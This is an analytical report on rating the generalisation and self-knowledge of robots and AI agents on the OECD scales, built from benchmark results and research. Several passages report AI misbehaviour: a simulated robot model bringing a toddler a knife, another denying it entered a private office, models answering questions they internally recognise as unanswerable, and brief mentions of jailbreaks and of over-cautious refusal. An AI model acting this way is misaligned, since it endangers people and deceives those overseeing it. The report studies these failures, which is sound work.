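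Even within one row, some changes are much harder than others. A new wall colour changes only what the robot sees, so its old movements still work. A heavier plate that looks the same requires different movements, but the robot can't see that beforehand. The OECD's phrase covers new tasks and new places but doesn't mention new instructions or new robot bodies. New objects could count as part of either the task or the place.

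It is also hard to establish that something is new to a particular robot. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it can be difficult to tell what counts as generalisation from a large set of training data, and they measure changes from the basic task instead. A tester then knows what has changed, but not whether the robot has seen it before. A robot trained on thousands of hours of kitchen recordings may have seen more courgettes than carrots. If the company keeps its training data secret, outsiders can't check.

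Even full access to the training data wouldn't always settle whether a test is new to a system, because novelty is a matter of degree. For example, a robot that has handled many cucumbers has little to learn about handling courgettes. Testers can make novelty more likely by using objects that didn't exist during training, such as random shapes from a 3D printer, and by keeping the test homes secret. Once developers know what is in a test, they can train for it.

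Good results on the training tasks do not show that a system generalises, because it may have memorised those tasks. Majumdar gives a limit on the expected gap between performance on the training tasks and on new tasks from the same distribution. With success rates between 0 and 1, the gap is at most √(2I/n), where n is the number of training tasks and I measures how much information the trained system holds about those particular tasks. With 1,000 tasks and an I of 5, the limit is 0.1, or 10 percentage points. With an I of 500, the limit is 1, which is the largest gap possible, so it guarantees nothing. An outsider is unlikely to know n or I for a commercial robot.

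### One system or many?

The OECD's ratings describe the state of the art, so they can pool the abilities of many systems, but generalisation is a property of a single system. Suppose four specialist robots each do a different one of the four jobs in the first table, with 99% success in every place, and can't do the other three. If each cell shows the best robot's result, every cell is 99%, but each robot's mean across the table is about 25%. Each robot generalises across environments but not across tasks.

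A company could combine the four robots' programs in one machine, with software that picks the right program for each job. This single system would do well in all 16 cells, but it would have no program for a new job, such as watering the plants. Majumdar's definition of generality excludes such a "bag of independent skills" by requiring that experience with some tasks improve performance on new ones. To check this, a developer could train one copy of a robot on 100 chores, leave another copy untrained, and give both chores that neither has tried. An outsider usually couldn't run this test, because it requires the untrained copy.

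Pooling is sometimes reasonable. Chollet notes that groups of people can solve problems that no individual can, and regards this as a real but incremental gain in generality. A hotel that rents a fleet of robots might care only about what the fleet can do. The claim should then be about the fleet, and the test should include deciding which robot to send. Similarly, if a company tunes a model separately for each test, it has tested several systems, even if they all have the same name.

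The OECD's experts should give robots a rating of 5 only if they can name one robot that meets the requirement by itself, with the same software throughout.

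## How well do current robots and AI agents generalise?

Robots usually cope better with changes in how things look than with changes in how they have to move. The best software agents now solve unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than a typical person, but agents still struggle with open-ended work such as research.

Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare. *X2Real* (2026), which presents a simulation benchmark for robots meant to do many jobs, points out that institutions differ in hardware, test environments and procedures. A success rate under fixed conditions is often enough to evaluate a robot with one job, but testers also have to vary the tasks and conditions for a generalist. A score of 60% on one test may therefore be a bigger achievement than 96% on another, depending on what the testers varied and how much help the robot had beforehand.

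### Changing one thing at a time

Gao and colleagues used their taxonomy of changes to a robot's task to design two sets of tests on real robots. In the larger set, a robot arm worked at a copy of a sink area from earlier research. The arm's four basic tasks were putting a carrot on a plate, putting a knife on a plate, turning a pot upright, and putting a plate in the sink.

Three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, took turns controlling the arm. Two, OpenVLA and MiniVLA, are open-source, and the third was an independent reimplementation of Physical Intelligence's π0. Each was trained on a large public collection of robot recordings, plus demonstrations at the test sink: 10 of the carrot and knife jobs and 50 of the other two.

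Gao and colleagues then made 55 changes, one at a time. For example, they swapped the sink for one of another colour, moved the camera, raised the work surface, and put typing errors in the instructions. Each model had five attempts at each of the 59 conditions (the four original jobs and the 55 variations), for a total of 885 trials across all models. Five attempts give little information about any single condition, but the totals for each kind of change are more informative.

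The models struggled with most kinds of change. They did better when only the scene's appearance changed than when they had to move differently, although they had a lot of trouble when the camera was moved. Gao and colleagues suspect this difference arises because the models first learn from huge numbers of captioned images, which may help them recognise a green plate as a plate but don't teach them how to pick up a wider one.

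Changes of wording caused more trouble than one might expect, given that all three models contain a language model. It is unclear whether a larger language model helps. The version with 7 billion parameters averaged 35% on changes of wording and the one with 0.5 billion averaged 18%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. More robot data helped more clearly. When OpenVLA was trained on a much larger collection that included many types of robot, its average on changes affecting both appearance and movement rose from 22% to 48%. It did not improve significantly on the three kinds of change that had been hardest for it: a moved camera, an object of a different size or shape, and instructions that identify one object by its position relative to another.

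The results also give some reason to doubt that a scale can treat generalisation as one property. Models that did well with one visual change usually did well with others (average correlation 0.84). The correlation was −0.07 between changes of wording, so handling a rephrased instruction did not predict handling a description such as "the orange object". It was 0.02 between different categories of change. These figures are rough because they come from only a handful of models, but they suggest that a rater who has seen a robot handle new colours should be cautious about assuming that it can handle new requests.

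The second set of tests used ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot, and thousands of hours of demonstrations that are not public. The 17 basic tasks were harder and included folding a dress. Across 68 variations and 390 trials, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device consistently beat π0 and an older kind of robot model. It could also follow instructions translated into a new language, where the others failed almost entirely. The scores measured progress through a task, so a half-folded dress received some credit. Google's model may have had an advantage, since three of the paper's six authors work at Google DeepMind and the test conditions came from the company's evaluation of an earlier model.

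Both sets of tests are easier than a real home in one way, because moving a robot to a friend's flat changes the lighting, the worktop, the plates and probably the wording of the instructions all at once.

### Language models at the controls

The models in those tests are now old. In 2026, general-purpose language models unexpectedly began to beat models built specifically for robots.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a simulated test of this ability. A language model controls a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, in ten household and industrial tasks. It practises each task five times and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. Then it attempts the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and task details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of these 100 attempts.

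This tests performance in new places more than on new tasks, because the model has already practised the job. The model gets only five practice runs and a set of notes, which is very little compared with thousands of hours of demonstrations, so 61% would be impressive by Chollet's standard of learning efficiency. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the model had already learnt about kitchens and robots from its original training. The average also doesn't show whether a model succeeded about six times in ten at every task or mastered six tasks and nearly always failed at the other four.

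How well a language model can operate a robot also depends on the controller between it and the motors. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learnt how to move. The team concluded that today's leading models can't control humanoid robots without such a controller. A robot rating for "GPT-6.2 Astra" is therefore incomplete unless it also names the robot and the controller.

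*全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports a second simulation test, on a platform named RoboColiseum. The four language models tested used the same control software and had the same tasks and instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 76.28%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 75.99%. The language models did far better than specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than a specialised model called Paimon at general manipulation, which includes opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

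In one failure, the model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When the instruction added that it should grasp the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. A rater could fairly attribute the failure to a lack of common sense, which the OECD doesn't require of robots until level 5, or just to a badly specified task, which a level 3 robot should be able to manage.

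The testers also removed parts of the control software to see which ones mattered. When the robot had no feedback on how far its last movement had missed, its success rate for following instructions fell from 90% to 80% and the time taken rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. Without a record of its earlier actions, it put a block into a box in only two of four layouts, down from all four. In both failures, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same unsuccessful placement.

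新智元 considers poor image quality a fatal weakness of all four models. Noise and obstructions on the camera lowered Claude's score by 0.20 and that of GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, by 0.77. How serious these drops are depends on the units, since 0.77 would be a collapse on a scale from 0 to 1 but hardly noticeable on the 100-point scale used for the overall results.

Good conduct doesn't transfer reliably from text to robots either. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions. But when controlling the robot, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew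 or suspected that it had. These results show that a tester can't infer how a robot will behave from how the same model answers questions. They don't show how often such failures would happen in a real home, because the scenarios were meant to provoke them.

### Gemini Robotics 2.5 in the laboratory and the factory

On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model built specifically for robots. The company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, such as serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than with an earlier baseline model, depending on the kind of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

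Those percentages are relative, so a rise from 40% to 80% counts as a 100% improvement. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives the actual rates for three tasks:

| Task | Earlier baseline | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Brushing rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

These are large gains, but the model still failed nearly half the time with the dustpan. On its product page for *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind promises "human-level dexterity", which seems premature given that failure rate.

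The previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, had similarly uneven results. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a humanoid with one type of hand succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb and 36% of the time at screwing one in. With another type of hand, it picked things up from a shelf 76.3% of the time, from a table 68.4%, and from the floor 45.7%. To a person, the tasks within each set are almost the same. If a rater had tested only unscrewing bulbs and picking things up from shelves, the robot would have looked much more general than it was.

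The two reports also show how hard it is to track progress between releases. Gemini Robotics 2 scored 32% on a dustpan task. Gemini Robotics 2.5 scored 52% on one, but the baseline it was compared with scored 0%. The baseline may have been a different model, or the robots' hands or the tasks may have differed. The 52% looks like a modest improvement when compared with the earlier 32%, but like a new ability when compared with the baseline.

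Gemini Robotics 2.5 has also controlled robots in two car factories. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), Apollo 2 humanoids, made by the American company Apptronik, sorted parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. They placed loose metal brackets in designated containers with a 96% success rate. A separate model tracked the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

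The robots were prepared specifically for this trial. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of further training had considerably improved the model's performance, and that it lost little of that improvement when it moved to the real production line (宋, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 2026). The trial therefore shows some generalisation across places, from the training set-up to a working factory, but almost none across tasks. It is not evidence that the robot could do 96% of factory jobs.

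The figure is also hard to interpret, because Google has not disclosed the number of attempts, how long each one took or the pace of the line. If the robot succeeded 24 times in 25, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. If it succeeded 960 times in 1,000, the rate is almost certainly above 94%. It also matters what counted as a success. If 96% is the rate for each bracket and a kit needs ten brackets, the robot would complete only about two-thirds of kits without a mistake. 智东西 quotes a reader who said that the other 4% is what matters on an assembly line.

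### How fast are robots improving?

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one index. The company, which evaluates robot models for their developers, reports that relative capability rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, compared with 2.4-fold in the year before. Nine of the ten highest-ranked systems came out in those three months, and language models rank first and second.

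The index is based on the odds that a system will beat π0. The leader's odds are now about 104 to 1, and three months earlier they would have been about 11 to 1. That ninefold increase corresponds to a rise in win rate from about 92% to about 99%. Against a weak opponent, a system can multiply its odds without learning many new jobs, just as a chess grandmaster's odds against a beginner are a poor guide to how they would fare against other grandmasters.

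Playground also gives a more direct measure. On five benchmarks that it has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months. Precision tasks, which had shown no measurable progress during that year, also improved sharply. This progress is fast, but the best system still fails more than one time in five on over half of the tasks, and Playground reports that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

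If the pace since September holds, Playground expects the top system to complete 90% of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, at about $12 each, though three months is a short period to extrapolate from. Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that in 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the market for personal robots was ten years away, and that in 2005 a South Korean minister predicted every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. They still think robots will arrive this time, partly because specialised models have begun to generalise to unfamiliar settings and transfer skills between robot bodies, and partly because of the sudden success of general-purpose models.

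The first two places on the index seem to conflict with RoboColiseum, where a specialised model was better at general manipulation than every language model. The language models at the top of Playground's list are newer, which may explain part of the difference. The two benchmarks also use different tasks and opponents. Neither result shows whether a language model or a specialist would generalise better to a job that neither benchmark includes.

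### Agents without bodies

Software agents are easier to test on novel tasks than robots are, because a tester can make a new environment without building a physical one. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's earlier puzzles, consists of abstract, turn-based games. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and how the game behaves, and then plan its moves. The designers set the difficulty by testing the games on people, who can solve all of them.

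OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model wrote down the rules of each game as it discovered them and invented its own shorthand for tracking the situation and planning moves.

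This is much stronger evidence of generalisation to new tasks than any of the robot results, because the games were unfamiliar, the agent had no instructions, and the comparison with people counted efficiency as well as success. But its range is narrow in another way. R&D World, a magazine about industrial research, cautions that the environments are bounded and deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same result. An agent that has worked out a game's rules can therefore rely on them for the rest of the game, but a robot can fold a damp towel the same way twice and get two different results.

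Work without clear rules is harder for agents. R&D World describes a preprint in which AI agents acted as independent researchers for six days with budgets of $3,000. They were fairly competent at reviewing the literature, writing code, running experiments and producing papers. But they repeatedly pursued weak hypotheses and had difficulty using reviewers' comments, and their papers received verdicts of "reject" and "strong reject". These agents may have been less capable than GPT-6 Astra, and many papers by people are rejected too. Still, the failures are informative because they occurred in the parts of the job that have no score. An agent playing a game eventually learns whether it has won, but an experiment can go perfectly and still not be worth publishing if its question is dull.

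The two results suggest different levels on a scale of general capability. A rater who cares most about new tasks would give more weight to ARC-AGI-3. The research papers would matter more to a rater who thinks the harder requirement is "highly creative goal-setting", which is part of the OECD's top level for robots.

### Placing two robots on the OECD's scale

The Mercedes-Benz trial and the simulated humanoid are useful test cases for the OECD's robot scale because the robot in the trial did one job reliably, while the humanoid did ten jobs less reliably. The table compares the published results with some phrases from the OECD's descriptors.

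| Requirement | Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz | GPT-6.2 Astra with a simulated G1 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2: short, well-defined tasks | Met | Met in 61% of episodes |
| Level 2: some surprises in a familiar task | Probably met, as loose brackets lie at different angles | Met in 61% of episodes |
| Level 3: tasks with several steps | Arguable | Depends on the task |
| Level 3: changes in lighting | Not shown | Included in the test, with 61% success overall |
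| Level 3: collaborating with people | Not shown | Not shown |
| Level 4: using feedback to improve | Not shown on the job | Partly shown: it practises and keeps notes |
| Level 5: generalising across tasks and environments | Not shown: one job in two factories | New scenes, but tasks it has practised |

Apollo 2 fits level 2 well, but two careful raters could disagree about whether it reaches level 3. The robot has to take brackets in the order the production line needs them, and a separate model keeps track of that order. One rater could call this a task with several steps, while another could call it a single step, picking up a bracket and putting it in a container, repeated many times. The second reading seems better because the robot never has to decide what kind of thing to do next, but the descriptor doesn't rule out the first.

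Raters could also disagree about what they are rating. The robot at Mercedes-Benz used a version of the model with weeks of extra training for that job. The basic Gemini Robotics 2.5 has done more than 200 tasks and can run on different bodies, including a two-armed robot with simple grippers. A rater who combines the basic model's breadth with the specially trained version's 96% is rating a robot that nobody has tested. On the factory results alone, Apollo 2 belongs at level 2.

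GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to place. It handles new rooms, new lighting and ten different tasks, which is closer to the description of level 3 than anything Apollo 2 did in the factory. But the OECD also requires reliability, and a robot that fails 39 times in 100 is not reliable. A strict rater might not give it even level 2 until it can do simple jobs dependably, although its successes may include jobs well above that level. A more lenient rater could look for tasks at which it rarely fails and rate it on those. The OECD doesn't specify what success rate counts as reliable. Raters also have to decide whether results from simulation count at all, because simulated objects don't break or get sticky unless someone has programmed them to.

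The evidence on ethics is just as open to interpretation. Level 5 requires a robot to make ethical decisions, and bringing a toddler a knife is plainly a bad one. Yet Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute much of the problem to models failing to understand their surroundings. If Haiku 5.5 didn't recognise that it was holding a knife or facing a toddler, one rater would mark it down for vision and another for ethics. Either way, a robot shouldn't get credit for this requirement by passing a written ethics test.

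These results don't give the OECD a strong reason to move robots as a whole from level 2 to level 3. The main obstacles are now reliability and working with people, more than coping with a new room. This is consistent with *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, which says current demonstrations generally involve limited sets of tasks, short deployments or controlled surroundings. Small errors also build up over long jobs, so a robot may do well for five minutes but not for a whole afternoon.

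Level 5 is further away, but testers could already collect better evidence about it. Mercedes-Benz could move the same robot to a third factory and give it a different part to sort, without further training. Raters would learn more about generalisation from that test, even if the robot's success rate fell to 70%, than from seeing it improve from 96% to 99% on the brackets it already sorts.

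## Should a system's grasp of its own limits count towards its level?

A robot that fails 39 times in 100 is much less of a problem if it can tell you beforehand which jobs it will get wrong. Self-limitation means declining, stopping or asking for help, and a robot might do this for two different reasons. The job may be beyond its ability, such as lifting a patient who is too heavy, or it may be able to do the job but not permitted to, such as taking the patient's wallet. The OECD's top level for robots joins the two in one sentence, but a robot can easily have one kind without the other.

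A robot knows its limits if it accurately predicts what it can't do. It could judge its own strength perfectly and still help a burglar steal a television, because refusing tasks it shouldn't do depends on rules that somebody has to choose and on whether the robot tends to follow them.

### Abilities and tendencies

Whether a robot acts on what it knows about its limits depends on its caution, which is a tendency rather than an ability.

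Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, explain why the two need different kinds of score. In a standard model from human testing, the chance of success on a task rises steadily with ability:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how steeply the curve rises, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The result never falls as ability increases.

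A tendency, which they call a propensity, can be too weak or too strong. In their example, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. An over-cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500. Each task therefore has an ideal band, from l to u, and the chance of success is highest in the middle of it:

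P = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ))

A sets the peak to 1, and a′ is the steepness, which is greater for narrow bands. With a band from −2 to 2 and a basic steepness of 1, a system at 0 always succeeds, one at 2 succeeds about 54% of the time, and one at 3 succeeds about 17% of the time.

One of the tendencies measured is ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things you know nothing about. Its opposite is prudence. A top level for prudence would make little sense, because a robot could reach it by declining every job.

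Prudence is also easy to change. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instructed 12 language models to be more or less prudent, at seven strengths, and the correlation between the instruction and the measured tendency was at least 0.89 for 11 of them. The same model can therefore change from reckless to timid if someone rewrites a paragraph of its instructions.

### Three robots and 100 tasks

Suppose three robots get the same 100 household tasks. Robot A attempts all of them. Robot B declines the 30 it rates as hardest. Robot C declines 30 at random, so its figures are averages.

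| | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 80 | 68 | 56 |
| Fails | 20 | 2 | 14 |
| Declines | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Could have done, of those it declined | 0 | 12 | 24 |

All three robots can do 80 of the tasks, so they deserve the same level on capability alone. B and C are equally cautious, but B judges its own limits much better. B avoided 18 of the 20 failures and gave up 12 of the 80 successes, while C avoided only 6 failures and gave up 24 successes.

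Whether you would rather own A or B depends on how bad a failure would be. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu et al., 2026) gives 1 point for a success, 0 for an error, and a value between them, c, for a safe fallback such as declining. A then scores 80 and B scores 68 + 30c, so B is ahead if c is more than 0.4. This means B is better if you would rather it left a task alone than attempted it with a 40% chance of getting it right. Most people would let a robot try to fold a fitted sheet at those odds, but not inject insulin. C beats A only if c is more than 0.8.

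The table doesn't show how well A knows its limits. A might have known exactly which 20 tasks it would fail and tried them only because it was ordered to. To find out, a tester could ask each robot before every task how likely it is to succeed, then check its calibration. A well-calibrated robot succeeds at 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success.

Calibration is necessary but not very demanding. If A said "80%" before every task, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence wouldn't help anyone choose which tasks to give it. If B said "97%" before each of the 70 tasks it attempted and "40%" before each of the others, it would also be calibrated, and its stated confidence would be far more informative. The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as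 0, so lower is better. A would get 0.16 and B 0.09.

Testers can also use confidence to separate B's judgement from its caution. If its owner told it to attempt anything with at least a 30% chance of success, B would try all 100 tasks and its results would match A's. A tester can vary this threshold and plot successes against errors. A robot that judges itself well has a better curve, and the rater doesn't have to decide how cautious a robot should be.

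To find out that B could have done 12 of the tasks it declined, someone has to override it and make it try. This is easy in simulation, but harder to justify when a physical robot has just warned that it might break something valuable.

### Language models that answer anyway

Researchers have tested language models' grasp of their own limits more thoroughly than robots', because a model's wrong answer in a test causes no physical damage. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose, but leaves out the dog's weight. They made unanswerable maths problems by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary ones.

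Models were nearly perfect at declining questions in Known Unknowns, a set about unknowable facts, but almost never declined when they should have on a medical set. Size hardly helped, as a Llama model with 405 billion parameters was about as good at declining as one with 8 billion. Training models to reason step by step made them worse at it, with abstention falling by 24% on average compared with the versions they were built from. It fell even in maths and science, where the training led to more correct answers.

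This variation matters for the OECD's metacognition scale, because the OECD used Known Unknowns as one of three benchmarks to develop it. A model's skill at recognising unknowable facts seems to be a poor predictor of whether it will notice a missing detail about a patient. The OECD rated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at levels 2 to 3, and agents generally below 3.

Those models are now old, but the incentive behind the problem remains. As Arora and colleagues point out, if training rewards only correct answers, even a wild guess is worth more than "I don't know". Giving some credit for declining is an obvious remedy, but with ordinary training methods this sometimes produced a model that declined every question. Their method discourages errors while still rewarding the model for solving problems.

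One experiment gave a small model with 4 billion parameters problems from AIME, a difficult American school maths competition. When told always to attempt an answer, the model got 79.1% wrong. When told to be careful and avoid guessing, it got 8.9% wrong, and its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower. It could solve at most about a fifth of the problems either way, so nearly all the change came from replacing wrong answers with "I don't know".

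The model was trained on maths, but some of what it learnt about its limits carried over to other subjects. At its most cautious setting, its average F1 score on AbstentionBench was 0.677, compared with 0.590 for a standard model of the same size. At a bolder setting, it was only 0.472. The score penalises both answering when the model should decline and declining when it should answer. A perfect score is 1, so the model had not learnt enough about its limits in other subjects to be relied on.

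*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to decline the unsolvable ones. It also proposes a way to reduce this. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise saw models express doubts in their reasoning and then give a definite answer. A rater who sees only the answers can't tell whether a model failed to recognise that a question was unanswerable or recognised it and answered anyway, though the second fault may be much easier to fix.

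Low confidence can also mean either that the model is likely to answer wrongly or that the question has no answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that a model's confidence in its answers separated right ones from wrong ones, but barely separated wrong answers from questions that had no answer. A household robot told to move a vase would need to recognise both when it would probably drop the vase, so that a person with steadier hands can take over, and when there is no vase, so that it can be given a different instruction.

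### Robots that ask for help

If you ask a robot to put the bowl in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal, it should ask which you mean. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for this called KnowNo. A language model suggests four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five. The robot goes ahead if only one score is above a cut-off, and asks a person to choose if several are.

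KnowNo sets its cut-off with a method called conformal prediction. It uses 400 examples with known answers to choose a cut-off that the right step would pass at least 85% of the time in similar cases. In an office kitchen, the robot completed 51% of its tasks when it never asked for help. With KnowNo it completed 76%, but asked for help in 67% of trials.

The robot had an acceptable plan in 87% of trials, which met the target. It completed fewer tasks because the guarantee doesn't cover physical errors, such as dropping the bowl. The guarantee holds only if the robot has seen its surroundings correctly, can carry out the step it chooses, and gets a sensible answer when it asks for help. A worse model can also meet the target by asking more often. With GPT-3.5 choosing the steps, the system still had an acceptable plan 87% of the time, but it needed help in 86% of cases. A success rate is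 therefore weak evidence of a robot's self-knowledge unless the tester also reports how often the robot asked for help.

For a top level, a more important limit is that the guarantee assumes new cases are exchangeable with the calibration examples, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes. This roughly means that they come from the same mix. A robot calibrated in office kitchens has no guarantee on a farm, yet a robot that generalises is supposed to work in places where nobody has calibrated it.

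More recent models often don't ask for clarification by default. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, showed models 1,250 images of scenes from robotics datasets, with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Examples include "Give me the rubber duck" when there is no duck, and "Put the keyboard inside the cup". The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or asked for clarification 39.0% of the time. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google made for planning robots' actions, did so 16.5% of the time. With better prompting, its rate rose to 93.6%.

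That is a large improvement, but a robot that declined everything would score 100% on these instructions, so the rate has to be read alongside results on reasonable requests. The benchmark is also only partly about a robot's own limits. Just one of its eight categories, missing capability, concerns the robot's equipment, for example by asking a robot without a sense of smell whether an orange has gone off. Other categories include tasks that a person couldn't do either, such as fitting a keyboard into a cup.

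Other researchers try to catch failures while the robot is working. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small program that reads the internal state of a vision-language-action model. When the model is failing, its internal state tends to enter the same region, a "failure zone", whatever the task. The program learns to recognise this zone and raises an alarm so the robot can stop or a person can take over.

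The usual measure for these detectors is the chance that they give a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing scores 50%. In simulation, one version of SAFE averaged 78% on tasks it hadn't trained on and 81% on tasks it had. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) improved on the method by having people mark the moment when a robot starts to go wrong. The better of its two detectors reached about 82% on unseen tasks for the robot models π0 and π0-FAST. For OpenVLA, the two detectors scored only 50% and 56%.

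SAFE originally reached 73% with OpenVLA on unseen tasks, and this fell to 55% when Ma and colleagues tested it. Both tests used the same set of ten tasks, but SAFE trained the detector on seven of them and Ma and colleagues trained it on only three, which may explain much of the drop. If so, self-knowledge has to generalise just as skill does, and a tester should check it on tasks that are new to both the detector and the robot.

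Recognising limits also takes more than one kind of alarm. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a detector that is good at catching dangerous behaviour with another that can warn earlier, before the robot starts moving erratically. Only the combination did well on nearly all of the six real-world tasks tested. An alarm is useful only if the robot then responds sensibly, much as a level 4 car has to bring itself to a safe stop. The alarm also has to come early enough, because freezing is not safe once the robot is holding a pan of hot oil over a toddler.

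These detectors are not part of the model that controls the robot, so a rater could object that an engineer, rather than the robot, knows the robot's limits. This makes no difference to a buyer, provided the detector comes with the robot and the rating mentions it.

### Robots that refuse

Tests of refusal need a standard for what a robot should refuse. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a large set of questions about whether actions are safe or desirable. In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind scored its models by how often their verdicts matched people's, using images and scenarios drawn from real injury reports. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model, performed similarly to a version for robots. ASIMOV-2.0, released with *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), covers rare injuries better and adds videos and physical constraints, such as what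 a particular robot can safely carry.

These tests mostly measure whether a model recognises danger, such as a frayed cable. That is an ability, and more of it is better. Refusing is separate, as the gap between the Claude models' written answers and their conduct in a simulated robot showed.

A refusal test should also include harmless requests, because a robot that refuses to touch knives can't help make dinner. EAsafetyBench, a benchmark that Yeke and colleagues describe, mixes malicious and safe instructions for this reason. Other benchmarks use jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick or talk a model into breaking its rules. A robot's refusal rate therefore depends partly on how hard someone tries to get past its rules, so it is difficult to judge the robot from that rate alone.

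Choosing the standard is harder still. Most people agree about boiling water and bleach, so matching their verdicts is a reasonable target in those cases. But people may disagree about whether a robot should tell a woman's husband where she has gone, and a model's score then depends on whom the tester recruited. Laws vary too, so a robot that mows the lawn on Sundays could lose its top level if it moved from England to Germany, where the law restricts Sunday mowing.

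Companies can also change what a robot refuses. The ASIMOV paper presents generated "constitutions", written rules for robots that can be tailored to a particular environment. A hospital might forbid a robot to serve alcohol while a hotel requires it to. The same robot would refuse different jobs in each, but neither set of refusals would make it more capable.

### Counting it, or listing it separately

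The best reason to include self-knowledge in a level is that general robots need it more than specialised ones. The manual for a fruit-picking robot can list what it can't do, but nobody can write that list for a robot meant to work anywhere, so its owner depends on the robot to recognise trouble. *SAFE* cites success rates of 80% to 90% for robot models on familiar tasks and 30% to 60% on unfamiliar ones. An owner who hears that such a robot "generalises" might leave it unsupervised on unfamiliar tasks, which it fails about half the time.

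Self-knowledge also saves work. A's owner has to inspect 100 finished tasks to find the 20 failures. B's owner has to do or reassign 30 tasks, but might reasonably skip checking the other 70, of which only 2 went wrong.

In some long tasks, caution improves performance. Arora and colleagues trained a language model to play Minesweeper, a puzzle in which revealing a mine ends the game. When trained with half credit for avoiding the mines without finishing, it won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. When rewarded only for winning, it won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%, often near the end, when it had little to lose by gambling. Arora and colleagues suspect that learning to play safe led the model into positions from which it was easier to win. This is a good argument for training robots to be careful, but a weaker one for adding a requirement to the scale, because the success rate already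 reflects the benefit.

A robot that could cook, clean and nurse superbly in any home but never declined a task could not rise above level 3 on a strict reading of the OECD's scale. A government that used the scale to estimate how much work robots could take over would badly underestimate the robot. So would a government worried about dangerous machines, because the recklessness that made the robot dangerous would also keep its rating low.

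The requirement also becomes harder to test as robots improve. If a robot fails at one task in 10,000, a tester could need years to collect enough failures to see whether the robot predicts them. And a robot that could do everything would have no limits to understand, though it would still need rules.

A separate scale would avoid most of these problems, and the OECD already has one for metacognition. The OECD could remove "understand their limitations" from the robot scale and rate robots on both scales. The metacognition scale grades tasks, not systems, so the OECD would first have to specify how often a robot may wrongly attempt or wrongly decline tasks at each level.

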